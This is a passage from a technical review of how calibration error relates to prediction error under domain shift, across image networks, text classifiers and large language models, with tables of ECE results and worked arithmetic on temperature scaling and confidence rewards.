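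On ordinary ImageNet, the newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while ViT had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer networks were underconfident. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 0.77.

As the damage grew, the ECE of the traditional networks rose with their prediction error, as in the earlier studies. The newer networks also made more mistakes, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, their ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ordinary ImageNet, while that of the traditional networks was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. On ImageNet-A, where every network lost a lot of accuracy, the calibration of the traditional networks got much worse. The calibration of the newer ones stayed roughly the same, and ConvNeXt's even improved slightly. The comparison on ImageNet-A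 is somewhat unfair to the ResNet-50, because the dataset's images were chosen to fool this architecture.

Chance variation can't explain the fall on ImageNet-V2. That test set is smaller and harder than ordinary ImageNet, so any bias from chance variation would have made the improvement look smaller than it was.

Hekler and colleagues found that shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in all six networks. The traditional networks were already overconfident and became more so, while the newer ones started out underconfident and moved towards correct calibration, in some cases ending slightly overconfident. ECE does not show this common direction because it ignores the sign of the difference between confidence and accuracy. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023), a comparison of Bayesian methods under shift, therefore reports a signed version alongside the usual one. In its experiments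 the two versions nearly always had about the same magnitude, because most models were either overconfident on almost all their predictions or underconfident on almost all of them. A researcher who reports the sign loses little and can tell whether ECE is falling because calibration is improving in general or only because an underconfident model is moving towards overconfidence.

### When temperature scaling does harm

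On ordinary ImageNet, temperature scaling easily corrects underconfidence, reducing ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. On heavily corrupted images, however, it gave EVA a higher ECE than no correction did, by 0.018 at severity 4 and 0.034 at severity 5. The three more elaborate corrections that Hekler and colleagues tried also worsened calibration at these severities.

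Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose that a network is underconfident by $u$ in-domain and that a shift raises its confidence relative to its accuracy by $s$. Without scaling, the network ends up with a gap of $s - u$ between confidence and accuracy. Scaling removes the initial underconfidence, so if it has the same effect on shifted images, the network ends up overconfident by the full $s$. Scaling therefore does harm as soon as $s$ exceeds half of $u$. For a network that starts out underconfident by 0.09, the outcomes are:

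| Effect of the shift ($s$) | Gap without scaling | Gap with scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| 0.06 | −0.03 | +0.06 |
| 0.15 | +0.06 | +0.15 |

ConvNeXt's results on ImageNet-V2 fit this rule. Half of its initial ECE is 0.047, and its ECE fell by no more than 0.037 on that dataset, so scaling should have helped, and it did. The rule works less well on ImageNet-A. Hekler and colleagues describe ConvNeXt as underconfident even there, yet scaling increased its ECE. One possible reason is that scaling changes confidence more on some images than on others. With two labels, a temperature of 0.8 raises a confidence of 0.95 to about 0.98, but raises one of 0.73 to about 0.78. Difficult images tend to produce middling confidence, so scaling may raise confidence more on them than on the clean images used to fit the temperature.

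Even after scaling, the newer networks had a lower ECE than the traditional ones under severe shift, so they were still the better choice. Scaling an underconfident network on in-domain data makes its probabilities accurate in familiar conditions but more overconfident in unfamiliar ones.

### An earlier case of the same pattern

Four years earlier, Minderer and colleagues had seen ECE fall as damage to the images increased in the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family. These models were strongly underconfident on clean photographs. After temperature scaling, their ECE rose with the severity of the damage, as it did in all the other families.

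It was also the only family in the study trained with label smoothing. To test whether label smoothing could be the cause, Minderer and colleagues trained networks of a related design, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of it. Before temperature scaling, some label smoothing always seemed to help, but the best amount depended on how badly the images were damaged. After scaling, the networks trained without label smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of damage.

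Hekler and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to Minderer and colleagues, who had found that newer model families combined high accuracy with good calibration. The findings do challenge that result on clean photographs. Under shift, however, the newer networks' ECE falls because they start out underconfident, and the same is true of EfficientNet-NoisyStudent.

It is less clear why ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA are underconfident. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularisation (training techniques that discourage a network from fitting its examples too closely) as possible causes, but they did not train the additional networks needed to separate their effects.

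Hekler and colleagues also took ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on about 10,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. They then damaged the test images with 15 distortions, including black corners and stray characters of the kind found in clinical photographs. This time, ECE rose with prediction error in all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. Because the architectures hadn't changed, Hekler and colleagues attribute the unusual behaviour on ImageNet to training, in particular to extensive pretraining on similar images. A hospital that adapts a ConvNeXt to its own images therefore can't count on the network's ECE falling under shift. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE of the four on the damaged skin images, and BEiT's ECE rose the least.

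### Why studies disagree about clean photographs

Hekler and colleagues found that the more accurate networks were worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for a much larger collection of 326 models, in which more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error. The relationship is probably weak, since accuracy is not among the properties the paper lists as having a statistically significant correlation with calibration error.

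Such a correlation depends on which models a researcher includes. Guo and colleagues identified depth and width as causes of poor calibration, and Minderer and colleagues likewise found that larger members of most families had higher ECE on clean photographs. Among different sizes of one design, the more accurate models would therefore tend to be worse calibrated. But some newer families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older ones, so accuracy and calibration could appear to improve together in a collection with one model from each family.

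Training matters as well as size. Hesse and colleagues compared groups of similar models that differed mainly in their training. Their measure of calibration error combines ECE with a variant of it and gives much smaller numbers than ECE, so the values in the table can be compared only with one another.

| Change | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 0.82 → 0.84 | 0.0048 → 0.0026 |
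| Transformers trained on a larger version of ImageNet | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
| Pretraining without labels, then further training of the whole network | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Pretraining without labels, then training of the final layer only | 0.81 → 0.75 | 0.0047 → 0.0029 |
| Vision-language models, such as CLIP, instead of ordinary classifiers | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |

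More training images improved both accuracy and calibration, and vision-language models were worse on both, so a collection with many of these models would show accuracy and calibration improving together. Pretraining without labels moved them in opposite directions. When developers then trained the whole network, accuracy rose and calibration seemed to worsen, though the change in calibration was not statistically significant. When they trained only the final layer, accuracy fell and calibration improved. BEiT and EVA, two of the three newer networks in the study by Hekler and colleagues, were pretrained without labels and then trained in full. The study included only six networks, so how they were trained could easily have determined the result.

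Recalibration can also change the comparison. Hesse and colleagues did not recalibrate the models, so a model that was consistently too confident or too cautious received a high calibration error even if a single temperature could have corrected it. Minderer and colleagues increased the pretraining data of a small BiT network from 1.3 million images to about 13 million and then to 300 million. Accuracy improved, but the ECE after temperature scaling stayed almost the same (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). Part of the benefit that Hesse and colleagues found from larger training sets may therefore be a better overall level of confidence, which an operator with labelled in-domain data could get from temperature scaling alone.

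## Does the link hold across tasks and kinds of data?

Most experiments on photographs used ImageNet and altered versions of it. Developers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it further on their own images, such as tissue slides or satellite pictures. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues studied this practice on a large scale in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) and found that a network's ECE was largely independent of its prediction error. Studies of text classifiers from about the same time found that the two errors usually rose together under domain shift. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different things.

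### Ten image tasks

Wenzel and colleagues grouped 36 datasets into ten tasks. The datasets within a task share their labels but come from different sources, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. They fine-tuned nine pretrained architectures on one dataset at a time and tested them on the task's other datasets, which gave 172 pairs of training and out-of-domain data. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the number of training images and other settings to produce more than 31,000 networks. The errors in the table are averages for their ResNet-50 networks.

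| Task | Images | Pairs | In-domain error | Out-of-domain error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 12 | 5.4% | 49.9% |
| VLCS | Photographs from four collections | 12 | 13.7% | 32.5% |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, product pictures and photographs | 12 | 18.0% | 43.1% |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 30 | 35.9% | 74.9% |
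| SVIRO | Simulated rear seats of ten car models | 90 | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| Terra Incognita | Wild animals at four camera sites | 12 | 17.6% | 69.8% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides from several hospitals | 1 | 3.6% | 19.5% |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 1 | 51.2% | 57.9% |
| iWildCam | Wild animals at many camera sites | 1 | 31.3% | 32.8% |
| RxRx1 | Microscope images of cells | 1 | 89.4% | 92.5% |

The shifts differ widely in how much error they add. Moving between the styles in PACS adds more than 40 points, while the new camera sites in iWildCam add less than two. SVIRO, the task with simulated car seats, supplies 90 of the 172 pairs, so it counts for more in an average over pairs than the other nine tasks together.

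### Calibration as a separate factor

To find out which measures vary together, Wenzel and colleagues ran a factor analysis. They made a table with a row for each network trained on a full dataset and a column for each of 16 measures, including prediction error and ECE on in-domain, corrupted and out-of-domain images. After putting the columns on a common scale, they approximated each column $c_i$ as a weighted sum of a few hidden variables, called factors:

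$$c_i \approx \lambda_{i1} f_1 + \lambda_{i2} f_2 + \lambda_{i3} f_3 + \lambda_{i4} f_4$$

The weights $\lambda$, called loadings, lie between −1 and 1 and show how strongly each measure depends on each factor. Four factors passed the usual statistical cut-off:

- An accuracy factor covers in-domain prediction error and measures close to it, such as log-likelihood and the error on images altered to fool the network.
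- An out-of-domain factor has large loadings on almost every out-of-domain measure and on nothing else.
- A calibration factor mainly covers ECE.
- The last factor covers demographic disparity, which is the difference between a network's predictions for two groups of images that an algorithm picks out of the data.

Because ECE has a factor mostly to itself, Wenzel and colleagues conclude that it is largely independent of prediction error. That doesn't mean the correlation is zero. The factors are uncorrelated with one another, so the correlation between two measures is approximately the sum of the products of their loadings:

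$$\mathrm{corr}(c_i, c_k) \approx \sum_j \lambda_{ij}\,\lambda_{kj}$$

As an invented example, suppose out-of-domain error loads 0.7 on the accuracy factor and 0.6 on the out-of-domain factor, while out-of-domain ECE loads 0.6 on the out-of-domain factor and 0.7 on the calibration factor. The correlation between them would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even though ECE has its own factor.

Factor analysis also models relationships as linear. If ECE first falls and then rises as error increases, as can happen in networks that start out underconfident, the linear correlation may be close to zero even though ECE depends heavily on error.

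### Comparing networks is not the same as moving one

Wenzel and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the networks on two measures. They did so separately for each of the 172 pairs and then averaged the results. They avoided pooling the pairs because a mixture of easy and hard datasets can produce a trend that no single dataset shows. (The factor analysis lacks this protection, since its table combines networks from all 36 training datasets.)

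However, an operator with one model cares about the difference between an easy dataset and a hard one. An invented example with three networks shows how much the two comparisons can differ.

| Network | In-domain error | In-domain ECE | Out-of-domain error | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0.03 | 40% | 0.22 |
| B | 6% | 0.02 | 42% | 0.20 |
| C | 7% | 0.01 | 44% | 0.18 |

On each dataset, the networks with more errors have lower ECE, with a correlation of −1 between error and ECE across networks. But each network's ECE is at least 0.17 higher on the new domain, and the correlation across all six results is 0.98.

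Minderer and colleagues found strong positive correlations that include the effect of shift, which the averaged correlations in Wenzel and colleagues exclude by design. Both results can be true of the same networks. A weak correlation across networks is no evidence that a given network will stay calibrated on new data.

### Three ways to measure ECE

How well ECE tracks out-of-domain error could depend on which data it is measured on. A developer can always measure it on in-domain test data. Wenzel and colleagues found that in-domain ECE correlated with in-domain error but, on average over the pairs, did not predict out-of-domain error.

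One reason is that in-domain calibration was a poor guide to out-of-domain calibration. Of all the measures in the study, ECE had the weakest correlation between its in-domain and out-of-domain values. ECE on artificially corrupted copies of the in-domain images predicted out-of-domain ECE significantly better than ECE on the original images did, although corrupted images added little for most other measures. A developer who has no data from other sources can therefore learn something about out-of-domain calibration by corrupting the test images. Of the in-domain measures, accuracy was the best predictor of out-of-domain accuracy.

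ECE on the out-of-domain data bears most directly on whether calibration error and prediction error are correlated. The main evidence is the factor analysis, in which ECE has its own factor but could still correlate moderately with prediction error through the out-of-domain factor.

Finally, a developer may have labelled data from several other domains. Wald and colleagues proposed that a model calibrated on several domains at once should also be more accurate on a new one. To test this, Wenzel and colleagues averaged a network's ECE for each pair over the remaining datasets of the task, which they call held-out domains. Networks with better calibration on the held-out domains tended to be more accurate on the new domain on Office-Home, but less accurate on DomainNet. This is a limited test of the proposal, because the team compared ordinary fine-tuned networks and did not train any of them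 to be calibrated across domains. Error on the held-out domains predicted error on the new domain much better than ECE did, and better than any other measure in the study.

### Where the correlation changes sign

The sign of these correlations is easy to misread because lower is better for ECE but higher is better for accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues orient their measures so that a positive correlation means that better calibration goes with better accuracy, and therefore that calibration error and prediction error tend to rise and fall together.

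The paper reports a strong positive correlation between calibration and out-of-domain accuracy on Terra Incognita, but a strong negative one on FMoW, where the networks with better calibration made more errors on the new satellite images. The calibration measure appears to be in-domain ECE, which the paper's appendix highlights for both tasks. The FMoW result comes from a single pair of datasets, and the Terra Incognita result from four camera sites.

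Wenzel and colleagues tested whether the correlations depend on how difficult the shift is. They ranked the tasks by the loss of accuracy from in-domain to out-of-domain data, adjusted for scale, and found no clear pattern. They also sorted the pairs by whether the images were real or artificial. Performance on corrupted images predicted out-of-domain accuracy better in one group than in the other, so the kind of shift can matter. But that distinction can't explain the contrast between Terra Incognita and FMoW, which both consist of real images. It also doesn't easily explain the contrast between Office-Home and DomainNet, which both mix photographs with artwork.

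Other explanations fit the data but remain untested. On FMoW, networks that were more accurate in-domain were also more accurate out-of-domain, and the shift added only about seven points of error. The negative correlation may therefore already exist in-domain, with more accurate networks being worse calibrated. Longer training could cause this if it made networks both more accurate and overconfident. On Terra Incognita, in-domain accuracy barely predicted out-of-domain accuracy, so the positive correlation there must have another source.

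The networks' starting confidence could also differ between tasks. Lower confidence goes with lower ECE if most networks are overconfident, but with higher ECE if most are underconfident. The same difference in training could then produce opposite correlations on two tasks. Reporting whether the networks are overconfident or underconfident on each task would test this.

The number of labels could also explain why the sign of the correlation differs. A network's confidence can't fall below 0.10 with the ten labels of Terra Incognita, but it can fall below 0.02 with the 62 of FMoW, which leaves more room for underconfidence. The correlation was also positive on Office-Home, which has 65 labels, and negative on DomainNet, which has 345. However, FMoW and Office-Home have almost the same number of labels and opposite signs, although the two results use different measures of calibration. In-domain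 error was also higher on FMoW than on Terra Incognita, and higher on DomainNet than on Office-Home. Four tasks are too few to separate these explanations.

A narrow range of error can hide a relationship. On SVIRO, average in-domain error lay between 1% and 5% for all nine architectures, so their rankings may reflect little more than chance. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that saturation explains why networks with the same in-domain accuracy performed so differently out-of-domain, because no architecture was consistently the best. But the narrow range could still weaken correlations with in-domain ECE, and more than half the pairs come from SVIRO.

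### Text classifiers when the domain changes

The early studies of text classifiers are closer to an operator's situation because they report each model's error and ECE before and after a shift. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained on large collections of text. Each has about 110 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. For comparison, they also tested Decomposable Attention and ESIM, two smaller networks without this kind of pretraining.

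They used three tasks:

- In language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The training data was SNLI, which consists of sentences derived from image captions, and the out-of-domain data was MNLI, which covers several genres.
- In paraphrase detection, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same. It moved from questions on the website Quora to posts on Twitter.
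- In commonsense reasoning, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations. It moved from the SWAG dataset to HellaSWAG, whose makers built it to exploit the weaknesses of pretrained models.

The slope in the table is the rise in ECE divided by the rise in prediction error.

| Task | Model | Error, in-domain → out-of-domain | ECE, in-domain → out-of-domain | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
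| Language inference | Decomposable Attention | 15.4% → 42.9% | 0.010 → 0.088 | 0.28 |
| | ESIM | 11.7% → 39.1% | 0.013 → 0.128 | 0.42 |
| | BERT | 10.0% → 26.5% | 0.025 → 0.070 | 0.27 |
| | RoBERTa | 8.8% → 21.2% | 0.019 → 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrase detection | Decomposable Attention | 14.2% → 16.6% | 0.034 → 0.098 | 2.58 |
| | ESIM | 12.3% → 16.0% | 0.037 → 0.084 | 1.26 |
| | BERT | 9.7% → 12.4% | 0.027 → 0.085 | 2.20 |
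| | RoBERTa | 8.9% → 13.3% | 0.023 → 0.096 | 1.64 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Decomposable Attention | 53.2% → 67.5% | 0.060 → 0.404 | 2.40 |
| | ESIM | 47.9% → 67.9% | 0.070 → 0.196 | 0.63 |
| | BERT | 20.6% → 65.5% | 0.025 → 0.126 | 0.23 |
| | RoBERTa | 17.6% → 58.3% | 0.018 → 0.119 | 0.25 |

Prediction error and calibration error both rose in all twelve cases, but the size of one increase doesn't predict the size of the other. On HellaSWAG, BERT's prediction error rose by 45 points and its ECE by 0.10. On Twitter, its prediction error rose by less than three points and its ECE by 0.06. Desai and Durrett deliberately chose tasks with large losses of accuracy, so both errors were more likely to rise than in a random sample of shifts.

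The slopes above 1 are surprising because, for a model that is overconfident in every bin, they mean that mean confidence rose while accuracy fell. BERT and RoBERTa were probably overconfident on Twitter, because the best-fitting temperatures there were 2.9 and 2.8, well above 1. If they were overconfident in every bin on both datasets, their mean confidence rose from about 0.93 to about 0.96, and an operator who judged them by mean confidence would have concluded that they had become more accurate.

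A change in what the labels mean may have contributed, though Desai and Durrett did not test this. The Quora labels depend on whether two questions mean the same thing, while in the Twitter dataset two posts count as paraphrases if they share a link. A confident prediction could therefore be right by Quora's standard but wrong by Twitter's.

### The effect of model size

Dan and Roth (2021), in *On the Effects of Transformer Size on In- and Out-of-Domain Calibration*, repeated the language-inference and paraphrase experiments with six pretrained models of the BERT family. The smallest had two layers and four million parameters, and the largest was the 110-million-parameter BERT. ALBERT has as many layers as BERT, but its layers share parameters. The table shows results for the move from SNLI to MNLI. The last two columns are for models trained with label smoothing.

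| Model | Error, in-domain → out-of-domain | ECE, in-domain → out-of-domain | Out-of-domain error, label smoothing | Out-of-domain ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 128 units wide | 18.0% → 52.3% | 0.026 → 0.196 | 43.4% | 0.037 |
| 4 layers, 256 units wide | 13.3% → 43.4% | 0.036 → 0.156 | 38.2% | 0.062 |
| 4 layers, 512 units wide | 12.8% → 42.4% | 0.036 → 0.146 | 36.1% | 0.068 |
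| 8 layers, 512 units wide | 11.3% → 36.9% | 0.045 → 0.154 | 33.2% | 0.069 |
| ALBERT | 10.9% → 32.9% | 0.009 → 0.084 | 31.4% | 0.042 |
| BERT | 10.7% → 30.1% | 0.027 → 0.073 | 28.7% | 0.050 |

All six models again had higher error and higher ECE out-of-domain, with slopes between 0.23 and 0.50. Comparing across models, as Wenzel and colleagues did, gives a rank correlation between error and ECE of only 0.14 in-domain but 0.94 out-of-domain, where the less accurate models were also the worse calibrated. In this small group of models, label smoothing alone was enough to remove the out-of-domain correlation, which dropped to −0.14 although the order of the models by accuracy did not change.

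When the test data changed from Quora to Twitter, the smallest model's prediction error fell from 15.8% to 14.1%, while its ECE nearly tripled, from 0.031 to 0.089. For the other five models, prediction error rose by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and ECE rose by 0.05 to 0.07. The Twitter test set has about 5,000 examples, too many for chance variation in ten bins to explain ECE increases this large.

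With label smoothing, ECE also fell under shift in single models instead of rising. In Desai and Durrett's experiments, BERT's ECE fell from 0.071 on SNLI to 0.037 on MNLI, and from 0.100 on SWAG to 0.057 on HellaSWAG. RoBERTa's fell from 0.064 to 0.045 and from 0.088 to 0.021 on the same shifts. They report accuracy only for the models without label smoothing, which lost between 12 and 45 points on these shifts. Label smoothing probably didn't prevent most of that loss, since it improved BERT's accuracy on MNLI by only 1.5 points in Dan and Roth's experiment. ECE probably fell because the models started out underconfident, as the image networks trained with label smoothing did.

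### Ten models on three text tasks

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, tested more kinds of model (BERT, XLNet, ELECTRA, RoBERTa and DeBERTa), each in a smaller and a larger version. They again trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSWAG, but reversed the language-inference experiment by training on MNLI and testing on SNLI. They also added a sentiment task, training on film reviews and testing on restaurant reviews.

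ECE rose out-of-domain for all five smaller models, and rose most for XLNet. Across the ten models, Xiao and colleagues report a positive correlation between out-of-domain ECE and out-of-domain error. The larger models contributed to this correlation because they had fewer errors and lower ECE out-of-domain than the smaller versions. In-domain, the larger models made fewer errors but had slightly higher ECE on two of the three tasks. Minderer and colleagues had found the same dependence on size in image networks.

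The correlation across the ten text models contrasts with the weak relationship that Wenzel and colleagues found across image networks, and the choice of models may be the reason. The text models differ in size and pretraining, and better pretraining could plausibly improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data. Many of the image networks share a pretrained starting point and differ only in settings such as learning rate and fine-tuning length, which need not affect accuracy and calibration in the same way. No study has tested this explanation by varying pretraining and fine-tuning separately on the same tasks.

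The three text studies use overlapping datasets. All three use SNLI and MNLI, two use the same paraphrase data, and two use HellaSWAG. Their agreement shows that the result can be repeated on a few well-known datasets, but it adds less evidence about other kinds of text than one would expect from the number of models.

The last table compares the results. "Positive" means that higher ECE goes with higher prediction error. For single models, strength is how much ECE rises per unit increase in prediction error.

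| Task | Study | What is compared | Direction | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten image tasks | Wenzel and colleagues | Networks, by error and ECE in a factor analysis | Unclear | ECE largely independent of error |
| Ten image tasks | Wenzel and colleagues | Networks, by in-domain ECE and out-of-domain error | None on average | Not predictive |
| Terra Incognita | Wenzel and colleagues | Networks, apparently by in-domain ECE and out-of-domain error | Positive | Strong |
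| FMoW | Wenzel and colleagues | Networks, apparently by in-domain ECE and out-of-domain error | Negative | Strong, but from one pair of datasets |
| Office-Home and DomainNet | Wenzel and colleagues | Networks, by ECE on held-out domains and out-of-domain error | Positive on Office-Home, negative on DomainNet | Not consistent across tasks |
| Language inference | Desai and Durrett | Each model before and after the shift | Positive in 4 of 4 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
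| Paraphrase detection | Desai and Durrett | Each model before and after the shift | Positive in 4 of 4 | 1.26 to 2.58 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Desai and Durrett | Each model before and after the shift | Positive in 4 of 4 | 0.23 to 2.40 |
| Language inference | Dan and Roth | Each model before and after the shift | Positive in 6 of 6 | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| Language inference | Dan and Roth | Six models on the new domain | Positive | Rank correlation 0.94, or −0.14 with label smoothing |
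| Paraphrase detection | Dan and Roth | Each model before and after the shift | Positive in 5 of 6 | ECE rose by 0.05 to 0.07, whether error rose or fell |
| Three text tasks | Xiao and colleagues | Ten models on the new domain | Positive | Described without a coefficient |

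## Do large language models show the same pattern?

In recent experiments with large language models, calibration error again tends to rise with prediction error, but how steeply depends on how developers trained the model and which kind of confidence researchers measure. These models write their answers in words instead of choosing among a few labels, as the text classifiers of the early 2020s did, so researchers have to decide what to treat as a model's confidence and which questions to treat as unfamiliar.

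### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and treat the model as an ordinary classifier. For a free-form answer, the usual measure is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and the fourth root of that product gives a geometric mean of 0.78. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. However, the measure reflects how predictable the wording is, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

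Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence stated before the model starts reasoning from confidence stated after it has answered. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve the question over many attempts. After answering, it can also draw on its reasoning and answer. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the best number before reasoning is 0.6 every time, while the number after answering should ideally be close to 1 on the six successes and close to 0 on the four failures.

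The third kind is agreement among repeated answers, also called self-consistency. If 70 of 100 further attempts give the same answer as the first, the confidence is 0.70. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all three kinds on nine reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer and had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. Agreement over 100 attempts had an average ECE of 0.090, against 0.197 for token probability and 0.268 for stated confidence. It was also much better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.836 against 0.655 and 0.635. However, it needs a hundred extra answers per question, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.0 in its wrong answer.

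### What counts as a new domain?

Domain shift is easy to define for a network trained on chest X-rays from one hospital, but harder for a language model. Developers train language models on a large part of the public internet and often don't publish what they used, so a set of trivia questions may be new to the model, or the model may have seen many of the answers or even the questions. Language models also have no fixed set of labels that could stay the same across domains.

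Researchers use substitutes for a known domain shift. They train a model to state its confidence on mathematics and test it on trivia, fit a correction to its confidence on questions in some languages and apply it to others, or ask harder questions. In the first two, the test data differs from the data used to train or correct the confidence, but the questions may still resemble the model's original training data. Harder questions need not involve any shift, since a difficult integral may closely resemble thousands in the training data. An easy sum may involve a large shift if it is written in a rare language.

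### From mathematics to science and trivia

Finlay and colleagues trained two existing models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested the models on held-out problems from the same collection, BigMathDigits, and on three other sets: GPQA (graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

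The table compares three versions of the model. The starting model had learned only to write its answer and confidence in the required format. The second version received a reward for each correct answer, whatever confidence it stated. The third, CALIBER, states its confidence both before and after reasoning, and received rewards for accurate confidence as well as correct answers. Each cell gives prediction error, then ECE for the confidence stated after the answer.

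| Model | Training | BigMathDigits | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Starting model | 23.9%, 0.208 | 64.3%, 0.419 | 37.1%, 0.276 | 94.9%, 0.720 |
| 7B | Reward for correctness only | 21.1%, 0.211 | 61.4%, 0.609 | 35.5%, 0.317 | 95.1%, 0.789 |
| 7B | CALIBER | 22.0%, 0.028 | 61.8%, 0.093 | 37.0%, 0.082 | 95.0%, 0.296 |
| 30B | Starting model | 24.9%, 0.137 | 46.0%, 0.248 | 47.4%, 0.298 | 96.4%, 0.887 |
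| 30B | Reward for correctness only | 16.7%, 0.162 | 40.1%, 0.400 | 42.6%, 0.418 | 94.9%, 0.942 |
| 30B | CALIBER | 18.3%, 0.022 | 42.0%, 0.025 | 43.0%, 0.111 | 95.1%, 0.399 |

Both errors are higher on every new dataset than on BigMathDigits, for all three versions of both models. The same is true of the four other training methods in the study, which makes 42 comparisons. The smallest increase, from 0.022 to 0.025 on GPQA, doesn't mean much because that dataset has only 198 questions.

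The slopes of ECE against error differ greatly between versions of the 30B model. For the version trained with a reward for correctness only, they are 1.02 on GPQA, 0.99 on TriviaQA and 1.00 on SimpleQA. For the CALIBER version, they are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.49. The correctness-only model's ECE almost equals its prediction error on all four datasets, as it would if the model gave every answer a confidence near 100%. Its AUROC, between 0.50 and 0.53, fits that explanation, because a constant confidence can't rank answers.

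The reward behind the lower slopes is a squared error. If the model states confidence $p$ and its answer is right with probability $q$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term doesn't depend on $p$, so the model does best by stating $p = q$. CALIBER applies this penalty to the number after the answer, using whether that answer is correct, and to the number before reasoning, using the share of correct attempts at the same problem. But the model receives these rewards only on mathematics problems, and what it learns there about its own reliability may not apply to trivia. On SimpleQA, the 7B version was right 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.296.

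Difficulty alone doesn't explain the increases. The 30B CALIBER model made almost the same share of mistakes on GPQA as on TriviaQA, but its ECE was more than four times as high on TriviaQA. The 7B version made far more mistakes on GPQA than on TriviaQA, yet its ECE was about the same on both. GPQA's science problems may be closer than TriviaQA's questions to the mathematics on which the models learned to state their confidence, though Finlay and colleagues did not test that. They chose which checkpoint of each model to keep by its ECE and AUROC on the BigMathDigits test questions, so the in-domain ECE values are probably a little too low and the increases a little too large.

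One of the other methods, which trains a model to state its confidence only before reasoning, shows how a low in-domain ECE can mislead. On BigMathDigits, the 30B version had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, and Finlay and colleagues suspect that it states nearly the same confidence every time. The published figures support this. A model that always stated 0.805 would match the 30B version's ECE and average squared error on all four datasets to within about 0.001. That value happens to be close to the 30B version's accuracy on BigMathDigits, which was 83%. Its ECE was 0.190 on GPQA and 0.183 on TriviaQA, where its accuracy was 61% and 62%, and its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.756.

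### Harder questions

Comparing many combinations of model and dataset is a more direct test of whether overconfidence grows with difficulty. Zollo and colleagues ran their nine models on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and PolyMath, and six of the models on three sets of general questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Across the 36 combinations, the ECE of both token probability and stated confidence rose substantially as accuracy fell.

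Their averages also give a rough slope for each kind of confidence. Prediction error averages 15.6% in mathematics and 50.1% in question answering across the published accuracies.

| Kind of confidence | ECE, mathematics | ECE, question answering | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, whole response | 0.102 | 0.293 | 0.55 |
| Token probability, final answer only | 0.147 | 0.445 | 0.86 |
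| Stated confidence | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.77 |
| Agreement over 100 attempts | 0.037 | 0.144 | 0.31 |

The slopes are approximate because three of the models were tested only on mathematics. Even so, all four measures had roughly three to four times as high an ECE on the harder tasks. Zollo and colleagues note that constantly high confidence looks well calibrated only while the model is nearly always right.

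Marking errors may account for part of the rise. In the question-answering tasks, an answer counted as correct only if it contained a listed answer or a listed answer contained it. A correct answer that was worded differently would count as wrong, which adds equally to calibration error and prediction error if the model is overconfident. This problem is more serious for language models than for classifiers because language models give free-form answers.

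### When calibration worsens and accuracy does not

Zollo and colleagues also developed a way to correct confidence without labels:

1. The model answers each question in a calibration set twice.
2. A program records 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't.
3. It fits a rising step function that converts the token probability of the first answer into the frequency of agreement.
4. In use, the model answers once, and the step function converts the token probability of that answer into a confidence.

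A single yes or no says little about one question, but averaged over questions with similar token probabilities it gives the right frequency. Write $S$ for the true rate at which further answers would agree with the first, $C$ for the corrected confidence, and $Z$ for correctness (1 or 0). The calibration error at confidence $C$ then has two parts:

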